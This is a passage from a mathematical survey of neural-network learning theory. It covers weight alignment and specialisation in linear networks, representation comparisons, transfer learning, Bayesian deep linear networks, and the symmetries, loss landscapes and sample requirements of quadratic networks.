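where e is the remaining error. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that w + a changes in proportion to itself, and w − a does so with the opposite sign. At any time, training has therefore multiplied every component of w + a by a common factor g and divided every component of w − a by the same factor. The output is a quarter of the difference between their squared lengths, so g is the only unknown.

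Since a·w is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, training can change the network's output by turning the vectors towards each other (alignment), turning them apart (disalignment) or changing their lengths (rescaling). Xu and Ziyin show that the cosine always moves in one direction during training. Vectors that start perpendicular align, but nearly parallel vectors turn apart, and may also shrink, if the output is too large. Exactly parallel vectors can only rescale, which Xu and Ziyin consider unlikely to amount to learning actual features.

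For perpendicular vectors of equal squared length N and a target of 1, the solution gives a final cosine of 1/√(1 + N²). With N = 0.01 the vectors become almost parallel, and with N = 1 the final cosine is 0.71. In a network with 10,000 hidden units and weights of typical size 1, N is about 10,000 and the final cosine is about 0.0001. This is the lazy case, where a tiny change in each of many weights is enough to fit the target.

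Xu and Ziyin saw similar alignment and disalignment in two-layer networks with four nonlinear activation functions. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, neighbouring layers also aligned, except when the starting weights were large. Their evidence that disalignment harms predictions is weaker. Larger starting weights lowered the test accuracy of an 18-layer image classifier, although it always fitted its training data perfectly. Xu and Ziyin attribute the drop in accuracy to disalignment because the final weights were also larger. But large starting weights can leave large final weights without any change in alignment.

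Xu and Ziyin can make training in this model lazy or rich from any of the standard random initializations by choosing a suitable learning rate and multiplying the output by a suitable constant, so width alone does not make training lazy.

### How the work is divided among hidden units

The same solution shows how the initial weights determine each hidden unit's share of the output. Suppose two units both have hidden weights of 0.001, but their readout weights are 0.01 and 0. Their components of w + a are then 0.011 and 0.001, and training multiplies both by the same factor. Once that factor is large, a unit's contribution to the output is proportional to the square of its component, so the first unit contributes 121 times as much as the second. If the two readout weights had been equal, each unit would have contributed half, and the network would have fit the data equally well.

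Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, study this effect by comparing how fast two hidden units of a linear network learn. If one unit has a sufficiently larger imbalance between its readout and hidden weights, it learns the whole task before the other begins, and the other stays inactive. They count this as specialisation, but it is weaker than recovering the weights of a target network, because the starting weights determine which unit is active.

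Jarvis and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks with two hidden units on labels from a target network with one hidden unit. For both ReLU and sigmoidal units, specialisation depended most on how unequal the initial readout weights were. This contradicts the 2019 conclusion of Sebastian Goldt and colleagues that sigmoidal networks specialise and ReLU networks do not. Jarvis and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Smaller initial weights in the first layers of the encoder and larger ones in the last made it separate properties of the scene more cleanly, with little change in reconstruction error. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

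Two networks with equal errors on a first task can behave very differently on the next, depending on whether their hidden units specialised or learned the first task redundantly. Elastic weight consolidation is a method that protects old knowledge by penalising changes to weights that were important for an earlier task. In Jarvis and colleagues' simulations, it worked well if the network had specialised, because the unused unit was free to learn the second task. If both units had learned the first task redundantly, the method either froze both or protected neither.

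### Comparing representations across networks and brains

Researchers often compare the hidden activity of two networks, or of a network and a brain, to judge whether they work in the same way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use linear networks to show how such comparisons can mislead. They describe all pairs of weight matrices with which a two-layer linear network reaches the lowest loss, regardless of how training might find them. The matrices G account for only some of the differences between these pairs. The hidden layer can also carry input directions that the task does not need, as long as the readout weights ignore them or cancel their effect. The hidden representations can therefore vary so much that Braun and colleagues could arrange those of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the output.

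They call a representation task-specific if the training data alone determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix also depends on the particular weights. Solutions that minimise the total squared weights are task-specific, as are those that minimise the squared size of the hidden activity plus that of the readout weights. For whitened inputs, both are the balanced solutions with D = 0, which is why small initial weights lead to task-specific representations.

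To test common methods of comparison, Braun, Grant and Saxe let networks wander at random among weights that keep the loss at its minimum:

- **Linear predictivity** measures how well a linear regression predicts one system's activity from the other's. The score depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Regression can undo any G, but it cannot restore input directions that a hidden layer has discarded.
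- **Representational similarity analysis** correlates two similarity matrices. The correlation fluctuated unpredictably if either representation was task-agnostic. It was stable between task-specific ones, but still imperfect when the two networks minimised different quantities, even if they computed the same function.
- **A fixed linear decoder**, fitted to the hidden activity at one moment, quickly became inaccurate although the network's output never changed. Neuroscientists observe a similar drift in neural activity while behaviour stays stable, and this result shows that such drift need not mean that the function has changed.

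Although many representations are possible, trained systems often have similar ones. Robustness to noise in the weights could explain this, because it selects a task-specific representation. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not, and accuracy on new data cannot, since it depends only on the function. The one-unit network shows the effect of weight noise. If both weights receive independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²(w_1² + w_2²) + σ⁴. For small σ, the network that started at (10, 0) is therefore about 50 times as sensitive as the balanced one, although both compute the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe prove that robustness to weight noise selects only task-specific solutions in two-layer linear networks.

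They found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units trained on MNIST. They reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants while preserving its predicted class for every training image. Preserving the class is less strict than preserving the output, but changes that left the output unchanged also produced task-agnostic similarity matrices. Several of these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original as noise in the weights increased.

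The conclusion that two networks can share a function but not a representation, or a representation but not a function, depends on how one defines function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar if they contain the same information about the task, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. Under these definitions, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task that the input determines, but the reverse does not hold. This is compatible with the work of Braun, Grant and Saxe, who are concerned with the function a network computes. Two networks with identical hidden layers but different readout weights compute different functions, yet an ideal readout could extract the same information from both.

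*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of comparisons between models and brains. It argues that similarity analysis and decoding accuracy can establish what a population of neurons does collectively, but not how the individual neurons divide the work. It recommends keeping these methods and adding measures of that internal organisation.

Under stochastic gradient descent, a network can gradually lose its dependence on its initial weights. This method estimates each step from a small random sample of the data, and the noise in these estimates means that D is no longer exactly conserved. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, model the effect of the noise as a small penalty on the average squared gradient. They prove that, among all deep linear networks with the lowest loss, those that minimise this penalty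 have the same representation in every hidden layer, up to rotation and scale. This holds across networks of different depths and widths, even if each receives the inputs through a different invertible transformation. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment in which two deep linear networks, trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST images, became aligned at every pair of layers.

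Ziyin and Chuang agree that almost all lowest-loss solutions lack this alignment, so their theorem is only about which solutions training selects. It also assumes that the errors left after training are independent of the input. This assumption generally fails if the target contains anything a linear network cannot fit, and the proof then no longer guarantees a common representation.

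## When learned features improve a linear network's predictions

Test error depends only on the function a network computes, so learned features can help only by changing which function the network learns, and on a single task they often don't. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) builds on a 2021 theorem by Yun and colleagues about deep linear networks with one output. Under gradient flow from very small weights, such a network converges to the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data as well as possible. Linear regression that starts from zero finds the same vector.

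The error of this solution serves as a baseline. Suppose that the d input coordinates are independent Gaussians with unit variance, that the true coefficient vector has length one, and that the labels contain noise of variance σ². Write ψ = n/d for the number of training examples per input dimension. For large n and d, the average squared distance from the noise-free target is

1 − ψ + ψσ²/(1 − ψ) if ψ < 1, and σ²/(ψ − 1) if ψ > 1.

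When ψ < 1, the training inputs span a fraction ψ of the input directions. The solution has no component in the remaining directions, which adds 1 − ψ to the error. The noise term grows without limit as n approaches d.

Hidden features can still affect predictions if someone fits a second model on top of them, reuses them for another task, or replaces the single trained network with a probability distribution over networks.

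### Ridge regression on features from one gradient step

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, train a deep linear network for a single gradient step and then fit a new readout to its hidden features. They use mean-field scaling, which divides the readout sum by the width m instead of √m. With this scaling, the output starts near zero, and the hidden features change by an amount that does not vanish as the network widens.

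For a fixed dataset and m → ∞, they compute the similarity of two inputs in hidden layer ℓ explicitly. It starts at x·x′/d, and after one step it is

x·x′/d + η²D_ℓ (c·x)(c·x′)/d², with D_ℓ = 1² + 2² + ⋯ + ℓ².

The vector c is the average of label times input over the training set, and η is the step size rescaled by the width. The step therefore stretches the representation along the one direction that correlates with the labels, with more stretching in deeper layers. Simulated networks with ten hidden layers matched this formula more closely as their width grew from 100 to 5,000.

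The second model is ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector to the squared error. With the original features, and up to constants, the solution w satisfies (S + λI)w = c, where S is the average of xxᵀ. Stretching the features along c reduces the penalty for coefficient vectors that point along c. This adds a multiple of c to the equation, so the learned features multiply the length of the solution by a factor of at least 1 and leave its direction unchanged. Without a ridge penalty, the factor is exactly 1.

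This rescaling can help because ridge regression shrinks coefficients most along directions in which the inputs vary little. Multiplying the result by a constant restores the coefficients along high-variance directions and leaves the others small, which is useful if the target lies partly along a high-variance direction. Bhandarkar and Hanin therefore study inputs with variance 1 + γ along one direction and 1 along all others, and a target whose coefficient vector has cosine ρ with the special direction. They let n and d grow with ψ < 1 fixed. In this limit, the constant stays above 1 only if k = η²D_ℓ/d does not vanish, which requires a large step or a deep layer. With d = 5,000, for example, k = 10 requires η ≈ 224 in the first hidden layer but only about 11 in the tenth.

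They prove that the learned features beat the original ones, each with its best ridge penalty, whenever

(1 + γψ)² / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³].

Below the upper limit, the original features are guaranteed to benefit from some ridge penalty. This matters because the two models coincide without one. An advantage can also occur outside this window. For ψ = 0.2, γ = 10 and σ² = 1, the window runs from ρ² = 0.13 to 0.48. At ρ² = 0.25, the error formula of Bhandarkar and Hanin gives a lowest error of about 1.08 with the original features and 0.93 with the learned features at k = 10. Always predicting zero would give an error of 3.5. The penalty that minimizes the error is also much larger with the learned features, about 7 instead of 0.1.

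The 14% gain does not require a network. The learned features only rescale the ridge solution, so one could choose the scaling constant directly. By the same formula, a well-chosen constant lowers the error to about 0.80.

If the inputs have no special direction (γ = 0) or the target is perpendicular to it (ρ = 0), the learned features predict worse than the original ones. For noisy labels, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the original features with λ = σ² then outperform the learned features at every combination of penalty and step size. This limit is specific to linear networks. Bhandarkar and Hanin cite a 2022 result by Ba and colleagues that one gradient step can improve a nonlinear network's predictions even when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

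### Transfer to a new task

In transfer learning, a network trains on a source task with plentiful data and then adapts to a target task with little data. Tahir and colleagues pretrain a deep linear network on unlimited source data, starting from very small weights. The two tasks have coefficient vectors of length one, with an angle θ between them. After pretraining, the last hidden layer represents each input by a single number, its component along the source task's coefficient vector.

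One way to adapt the network is to freeze its hidden layers and fit only the readout. The expected error on the target task is then

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

The first term is the part of the target that the frozen features cannot express. The second is the error from estimating one coefficient from n examples, with the unexpressed part of the target acting as extra noise. This error doesn't depend on d, which is why frozen features do so well when data are scarce.

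Fine-tuning trains all the weights, starting from the pretrained ones. For large n and d with ψ < 1, it changes the baseline error by (1 − ψ)(1 − 2cos θ). This is because the network keeps the source coefficients in directions that the target data do not cover, whereas a network trained from scratch has zeros there. The squared distance from the target coefficients is 2 − 2cos θ for the source coefficients and 1 for zeros, so the source coefficients are better if θ is below 60 degrees and worse if it is above. Ordinary linear regression that starts from the source coefficients has the same expected error. If ψ > 1, the data determine a unique solution, so pretraining does not affect the fine-tuned network.

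The following errors are for d = 500 and σ = 0.2, a setting that Tahir and colleagues also simulated:

| Target examples | From scratch | Frozen, 45° | Fine-tuned, 45° | Frozen, 75° | Fine-tuned, 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

At 45 degrees, frozen features improve predictions with 100 examples but worsen them between about 274 and 456 examples, and again above 540. At 75 degrees and 100 examples, fine-tuning does worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1.

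Between 456 and 540 examples, the frozen features again give lower error, but only because training from scratch strongly amplifies the noise when n is close to d. In that range, even features perpendicular to the target can appear to help. A well-chosen ridge penalty would keep the error from scratch at about 0.18 near n = d, and Tahir and colleagues confirm in simulations that regularisation removes this anomaly. A ridge penalty on the transferred readout, however, does not prevent harm. With many target examples, the error becomes 1 − cos²θ(1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)², which rises with λ because the penalty shrinks the one useful feature.

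They also tested frozen features in ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units and 100 input dimensions. The target network had 100 hidden units, and they created source tasks by removing some of them. After pretraining, the hidden-layer similarities between inputs almost matched those in the source network. The error of networks trained from scratch fell roughly as n^(−1.18), and the frozen features began to do harm near the point where this error dropped below the part of the target that the features could not express. This prediction became more accurate as n grew, but it relied on a measured learning curve, whereas the linear case has a formula. In another experiment, pretraining between the lazy and rich extremes avoided harm, apparently because the network kept some features that the source task did not need.

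### Distributions over deep linear networks

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data, and conditions it on the training data to get the posterior. The main exact results are for posteriors containing only networks that fit the training data perfectly. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solve this case for H hidden layers of width m and a single output. They let n, d and m grow in fixed proportion, with n < d, and assume no particular distribution of inputs or labels.

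Their method averages over the weights one layer at a time, from the output backwards. Each layer leaves behind a number that multiplies the kernel x·x′/d, an effect they call kernel renormalisation. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior whose variance is 1 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The average prediction is then the same as that of the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data, whatever the depth and width. Individual networks drawn from the posterior scatter around it with variance

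q^H |x_⊥|²/d, where 1 − q = (n/m)(1 − r/q^H).

Here x_⊥ is the part of x outside the span of the training inputs, and r is d/n times the squared length of the shortest vector that fits the training data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and the labels are noise-free, r estimates the squared length of the true coefficient vector. Under the prior, that squared length has mean 1.

In an infinitely wide network of fixed depth, q is 1 and the data have no effect on the scatter. At finite width, the factor q^H moves from 1 towards r. When n = m, it equals r^(H/(H+1)). For r = 4, this is 2 with one hidden layer, 3.2 with five and 3.5 with ten, and it approaches 4 as depth increases. Training data therefore influence predictions even in directions that no training input covers, which cannot happen in Bayesian linear regression with a fixed prior. *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized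 linear Bayesian neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) interprets finite networks of this kind as data-dependent mixtures of kernel predictors with different scales.

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) derives exact formulas for networks of any size with one output. It uses them to compare architectures by their evidence, which is the probability density that a model assigns to the training labels before fitting them. For large datasets, the evidence is highest when the factor on the variance equals r. Adjusting the variance of the prior can bring the factor to r at any depth, but the right adjustment depends on the data. With the fixed prior above, the factor can reach r only through the choice of depth.

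If depth and the number of examples are both large but much smaller than the width, the factor depends on the architecture only through the effective depth Hn/m. For r = 4, it is about 2.2, 3.6 and 3.9 at effective depths of 1, 10 and 100. If depth instead grows in proportion to width and dataset size, the factor reaches r in the limit. A network of fixed depth generally has exponentially lower evidence than one whose depth grows this way.

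Hanin and Zlokapa describe the resulting predictions as optimal, but higher evidence does not always mean lower test error. Suppose that n = d/2, that the labels have no noise, and that the true coefficient vector has squared length 4. The average prediction has an error of 2 at every depth. A single network drawn from the posterior varies around that average, which raises the error to 2.5 in the infinitely wide case and 4 in the infinitely deep one. Depth improves the estimate of uncertainty in this example, since the deep network's variance of 2 matches the actual squared error of the average prediction, while the wide network's variance of 0.5 is far too small. If the true squared length is 1/4 instead, depth lowers the error of a single draw from 0.625 to 0.25, because typical coefficients under the prior are then too large.

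Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022), in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, find that the best trained network is as wide as possible if the coefficients are larger than expected under the prior, and as narrow as possible if they are smaller. They use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and check its predictions numerically.

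The average prediction does change if the posterior also allows imperfect fits. In Li and Sompolinsky's solution, it becomes that of a ridge regression with penalty T/q^H, where T sets how much training error the posterior allows. The penalty then depends on the data through q, and for some tasks a positive T lowers the test error.

### Only weak feature learning?

Barbier and colleagues object that deep linear networks show only weak feature learning. They add that when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the width, fully connected networks learn features to such a limited extent that they are equivalent to kernel models with optimal regularisation. The Bayesian results fit this description closely. According to Hanin and Zlokapa, a model with no hidden layers and a suitably tuned prior makes the same predictions as an infinitely deep network.

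It does not follow that training the hidden layers has no benefit. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues compare fully trained networks with networks of the same shape whose hidden weights stay random. The table applies their formulas to one hidden layer, noise-free labels, n = d/2, and a prior that matches the length of the true coefficient vector. The last two columns give the error after averaging predictions over the posterior, which removes the scatter:

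| Width κ = m/d | Single draw, random features | Single draw, fully trained | Average, random features | Average, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 3.08 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

The error with random features grows without limit as the width approaches the number of examples from above. The trained network avoids this because its hidden weights can adapt to the data. In wide networks the benefit is small. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues find that for single draws it shrinks as the square of n/m, so it does not appear in a first-order correction to the infinite-width theory. The benefit is easier to see in the averaged predictions, where it shrinks in proportion to n/m. In this example, however, training only removes the error that the random layer introduced, and the trained network does no better than linear regression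 without a hidden layer.

Training also changes the hidden representation, depending on the task. Li and Sompolinsky find that the average similarity matrix of a hidden layer gains a term proportional to yyᵀ, where y lists the training labels, so inputs with similar labels become more similar. Each entry changes only by an amount of order 1/m, but the changes across all n² entries add up to a change of order n/m along y. When the network has several outputs, the size of the change differs between combinations of outputs. Li and Sompolinsky also trained a network with three hidden layers on four MNIST digits, which they grouped into two broader categories. The label-related part of the similarity matrix grew stronger from layer to layer, and in deeper layers the distinction between the two categories increasingly outweighed the distinctions between individual digits.

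## Why a quadratic network's output does not determine its weights

Like a deep linear network, a quadratic network can compute the same function with many different hidden weights. If its readout weights are equal, rotating the hidden weights does not change the output. This is why a learner cannot recover the individual weights of a large target network with random Gaussian weights, even with unlimited data.

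### From weights to a single matrix

Suppose all readout weights equal 1, and let W have the weight vectors w_j as its rows. The output is then the squared length of Wx:

f(x) = (w_1·x)² + ⋯ + (w_m·x)² = |Wx|² = xᵀSx, with S = WᵀW.

Because the output xᵀSx is linear in S, each training example gives one linear equation for the entries of S. Learning the network therefore amounts to estimating S from linear measurements, a problem called matrix sensing. Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) apply ideas from matrix sensing to quadratic networks in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*.

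The reduction also works when the target network is noisy. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, add independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit before squaring. They argue that in high dimensions the labels then behave like measurements of S with a single Gaussian noise term.

The test error depends on the weights only through S. Let A be the difference between the trained network's S and the target's. For independent Gaussian inputs with unit variance, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, calculate the average squared error as

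2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since tr(A²) is the sum of the squares of all entries of A, the error is zero only if the two matrices are equal.

The network's outputs during training do not determine its weights either. *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) shows that under gradient flow, the rate of change of S depends only on S and the data. Two networks that start with the same S therefore compute the same function throughout training, even if their hidden weights differ.

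### Rotating the hidden units

Let O be a rotation of the hidden layer (again including reflections), so that OᵀO is the identity. If OW replaces W, then

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW,

so S and the output stay the same. With two units and a rotation by 45 degrees, this gives

x_1² + x_2² = ((x_1 + x_2)/√2)² + ((x_1 − x_2)/√2)².

The units on the left respond to x_1 and x_2 separately, and those on the right respond to their sum and difference. Any other pair of perpendicular directions would also work. All these networks produce identical labels, so more data cannot distinguish them.

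Gamarnik and colleagues prove that if the inputs have a continuous distribution, two networks of the same width that give the same outputs have weights that differ only by a rotation. The difference between the outputs is the polynomial xᵀAx, where A is the difference between the networks' S matrices. Unless this polynomial is zero everywhere, it equals zero with probability zero, so networks that agree on random inputs must have the same S. Two weight matrices of the same size with the same WᵀW always differ by a rotation. The result can fail without a continuous distribution. If every coordinate is +1 or −1, x_1² and x_2² both equal 1, so networks with different S can agree on every input.

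Deep linear networks have more freedom in their weights, since any invertible matrix G can act on their hidden layer without changing the output. But rotating a linear network's hidden layer preserves all similarities between inputs, whereas in a quadratic network a rotation can change them because the squaring comes afterward. In the two-unit example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the hidden representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the network on the left. In the network on the right, both have the representation (1/2, 1/2), so its hidden layer does not distinguish them.

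The two networks do the original task equally well, but this difference matters if someone reuses the hidden layer for another task. With a new readout, the left network can compute x_1² − x_2² but not x_1x_2, and the reverse is true of the right network.

Every network with one hidden layer has some redundancy, because swapping two hidden units along with their readout weights leaves the output unchanged. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) traces many of the degenerate directions in the loss landscape to symmetries of the weights. Quadratic networks are unusual because their symmetries form a large continuous family. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has 10,000 hidden weights, and the rotations of its hidden layer that preserve the output have 4,950 free parameters. The function therefore determines only 5,050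 independent combinations of the weights.

### What the function does determine

The function determines S and therefore properties that follow from S, such as the span of the weight vectors and their total squared length, which is the trace of S. If Sz = 0 for a direction z, then |Wz|² = zᵀSz = 0, so z is perpendicular to every weight vector. The weight vectors therefore span the same space as the eigenvectors of S with nonzero eigenvalues. A quadratic network that learns the target function has found the subspace spanned by the target's weight vectors, but its units need not match the target's.

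This argument also works for unequal readout weights if they are all positive. With mixed signs, the function may not depend on every direction in the span, because two units with the same weight vector and readout weights of +1 and −1 cancel each other.

Recovering the individual weight vectors requires additional knowledge. Suppose the target's weight vectors are known to be perpendicular and of length one, with distinct, nonzero readout weights a_j. The sum

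S = a_1w_1w_1ᵀ + a_2w_2w_2ᵀ + ⋯

is then the eigendecomposition of S, and each eigenvector is unique up to its sign, which squaring removes anyway. If the readout weights were equal, any rotation of the w_j within their span would give the same S. Perpendicularity is also essential, as this example shows:

2x_1² + x_2² = (x_1 + x_2/√2)² + (x_1 − x_2/√2)².

The network on the left has perpendicular weight vectors and readout weights of 2 and 1. The network on the right has equal readout weights, and its weight vectors are about 71 degrees apart. Nobody could tell from the labels which network generated them without knowing that the target's weight vectors are perpendicular.

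Even when the target's directions can be identified, the trained network's units need not point along them. If the readout weights are fixed at 1, training on 2x_1² + x_2² might end with the network on the right. A researcher could find the target's directions by computing the eigenvectors of the network's S, but neither hidden unit has specialised.

### Why the prior matters

W and OW fit the labels equally well, so only prior knowledge about the weights can make one more probable than the other. A prior that favours some rotations could therefore still make recovery possible. If the prior makes all weights independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, its density depends only on the sum of the squared weights, which rotations preserve. Every rotation of the target's weights is then equally probable, and the typical overlap between a trained unit and a target unit shrinks to zero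 as the number of units grows.

However, if the prior allows only the values +1 and −1, S can determine the weights up to the order and signs of the units. For example, suppose the target has weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so S is twice the identity. Infinitely many weight matrices give this S, but only eight have all entries equal to +1 or −1, and those eight differ only in the order and signs of their units. The later section on general activations discusses recovering binary weights in large networks.

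In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extend the argument for Gaussian weights to unequal readout weights at linear width. If half the readout weights are +1 and half are −1, the units within each half can still be rotated among themselves. For continuously distributed readout weights, they group units with nearly equal readout weights into bins, rotate the units within each bin, and narrow the bins only after letting the network grow. This last step is heuristic.

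The extension is consistent with the recovery of perpendicular vectors when the readout weights are distinct. A few random Gaussian vectors in a high dimension are almost perpendicular, so they can also be recovered when the readout weights are distinct. At linear width, however, the small overlaps between many vectors add up, and the readout weights lie so close together that these overlaps thoroughly mix the eigenvectors of S.

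A small hint about the target's weights would not help either. Barbier and colleagues point out that the freedom to rotate the weights is of order d², as large as the amount of information in them. The freedom to reorder units and flip their signs is negligible by comparison.

The symmetry argument is more reliable here than the approximate formula that the same paper derives for general activations. When applied directly to squaring with Gaussian weights, the formula can contradict a rigorous result by giving a positive overlap at small κ. Barbier and colleagues suspect numerical error, because the quantity they maximise differs by at most about 1% between the two solutions. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) predicts that, for Gaussian weights, specialisation requires an activation with polynomial terms above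 degree two.

### Width and the training landscape

Widening a quadratic network beyond d hidden units adds no new functions. With equal positive readout weights, S is a positive semidefinite d-by-d matrix, and d units with weight vectors √λ_i q_i can produce it, where λ_i and q_i are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. With m < d hidden units, the rank of S cannot exceed m, so the set of available functions is not convex. For example, one unit can compute x_1² or x_2², but their average requires two units.

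With d or more units, the network can represent every positive semidefinite S. These matrices form a convex set, and the squared loss is a convex function of S. The loss is still not convex in the weights, but *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) proves that every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict. The theorem holds for any training set and any smooth convex loss, with weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and with readout weights fixed at 1.

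To see why, let M be the gradient of the loss with respect to S. The gradient with respect to W is 2WM, so WM = 0 wherever training can stop. There are two cases:

- **W has rank d.** Then M must be zero, and a convex function has its minimum where its gradient is zero.
- **W has lower rank.** With at least d hidden units, the hidden layer then has an unused direction u of length one, for which Wᵀu = 0. Adding a small change εuzᵀ to W adds ε²zzᵀ to S, which changes the loss by about ε²zᵀMz. If this is negative for some z, the point is a strict saddle. If it is never negative, convexity implies that no other positive semidefinite matrix gives a lower loss.

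Du and Lee also cover narrower networks, provided that m(m + 1)/2 exceeds the number of training examples and a tiny random term is added to the loss. For 5,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, 100 hidden units are enough. But both theorems apply to arbitrary labels, including random ones, so a good landscape does not imply that the network learns the right function.

The results also depend on keeping the readout weights fixed. Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020) show in *No Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* that training these weights too can create local minima that are not global. With one input coordinate and one hidden unit, the output is aw²x². If the target is x², the loss is proportional to (1 − aw²)². At a = −1 and w = 0, any small change to w increases the loss, and changing only a has no effect, so gradient descent cannot escape. They prove that for networks with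 at least d units, adding a trainable multiple of |x|² to the output lets gradient descent reach a global minimum from almost every random start.

*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) classifies all points of zero gradient for quadratic networks that learn from a quadratic target with Gaussian inputs. Its theorem is a variant of the classical result that the best low-rank approximation of a matrix keeps its largest singular values.

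### How many examples determine the function

A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so d(d + 1)/2 independent measurements determine S. Gamarnik and colleagues prove that random inputs from a continuous distribution give independent measurements with probability one. So with noise-free labels and n ≥ d(d + 1)/2 examples, every quadratic network with equal readout weights that fits the training data exactly computes the target function everywhere, whatever its width. In 100 dimensions, this takes 5,050 examples. With fewer examples, if the target's weight vectors span the input space, some network with at least d units fits the data but is wrong on other inputs. Both results extend to unequal positive readout weights.

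Gamarnik and colleagues also prove that gradient descent finds the target function if it starts from a sufficiently low loss. They describe this as recovering the planted weights, but they prove only that gradient descent recovers WᵀW, which determines the weights up to a rotation. When the planted weights are random, they can guarantee a suitable start only if the network's width exceeds a constant times d². By their account, an earlier landscape theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee covers only sample sizes below a small multiple of d², where fitting the data exactly does not guarantee finding the target function.

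Narrow targets need fewer examples because S must be positive semidefinite. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is x_1² and the training data include the input (0, 1) with label 0. This gives S_22 = 0, and a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal must have zeros throughout that row and column. One example has therefore determined two entries of S. For a target with m* hidden units, where m* < d, and a trained network with at least d, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimate the required number as

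n = d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2.

In 100 dimensions, the threshold is 199 examples for one target unit and 585 for five. It has been proven only for m* = 1 and d → ∞, where it is 2d. Below 2d, other matrices almost certainly fit the data too. Above 2d, the probability that the target is the only solution stays above zero but may be less than one. For larger m*, the formula rests on a heuristic count and on simulations with at most 16 input dimensions.

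The extra width seems to help gradient descent. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite simulations in which a network with one hidden unit needed about 7d examples to learn a single-unit target. For a network with at least d units, their threshold for the same target is 2d. At linear width, their threshold formula has the same leading term as the sharp threshold that Maillard and colleagues derive for the best possible method.

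## The best possible learning of a wide quadratic network

A quadratic network whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension d has of order d² weights, and learning its function requires of order d² examples. *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) studies target networks with random Gaussian weights, Gaussian inputs and widths proportional to d. It finds that if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, no method predicts better than ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty. To any learner with so few examples, the labels look like a random linear function of the input plus noise, with the target's entire nonlinear part acting as the noise.

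The derivation uses the replica method and several conjectures, and it assumes odd activation functions, which excludes squaring. The conclusion is worse for a quadratic target, because with Gaussian inputs the target has no linear part to learn. The formula derived below implies that when n is proportional to d, no method does noticeably better than predicting without any data.

Cui and colleagues expected on the order of d² examples to be enough, because the number of unknown weights is also of order d². They tested this on a small target network with 30 inputs and 20 hidden ReLU units. With that many examples, a trained network with 30 hidden units reached an error of about 10⁻⁵, while the error of kernel regression was about a thousand times larger. The kernel model could learn only a quadratic approximation to the target. This limitation doesn't apply when the target is itself quadratic,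 so any advantage a network still has in that case must have another source.

### The learning problem

Maillard and colleagues calculate the Bayes-optimal error for n proportional to d². Their target network produces the label

y = (1/m)[(w_1·x/√d + z_1)² + ⋯ + (w_m·x/√d + z_m)²].

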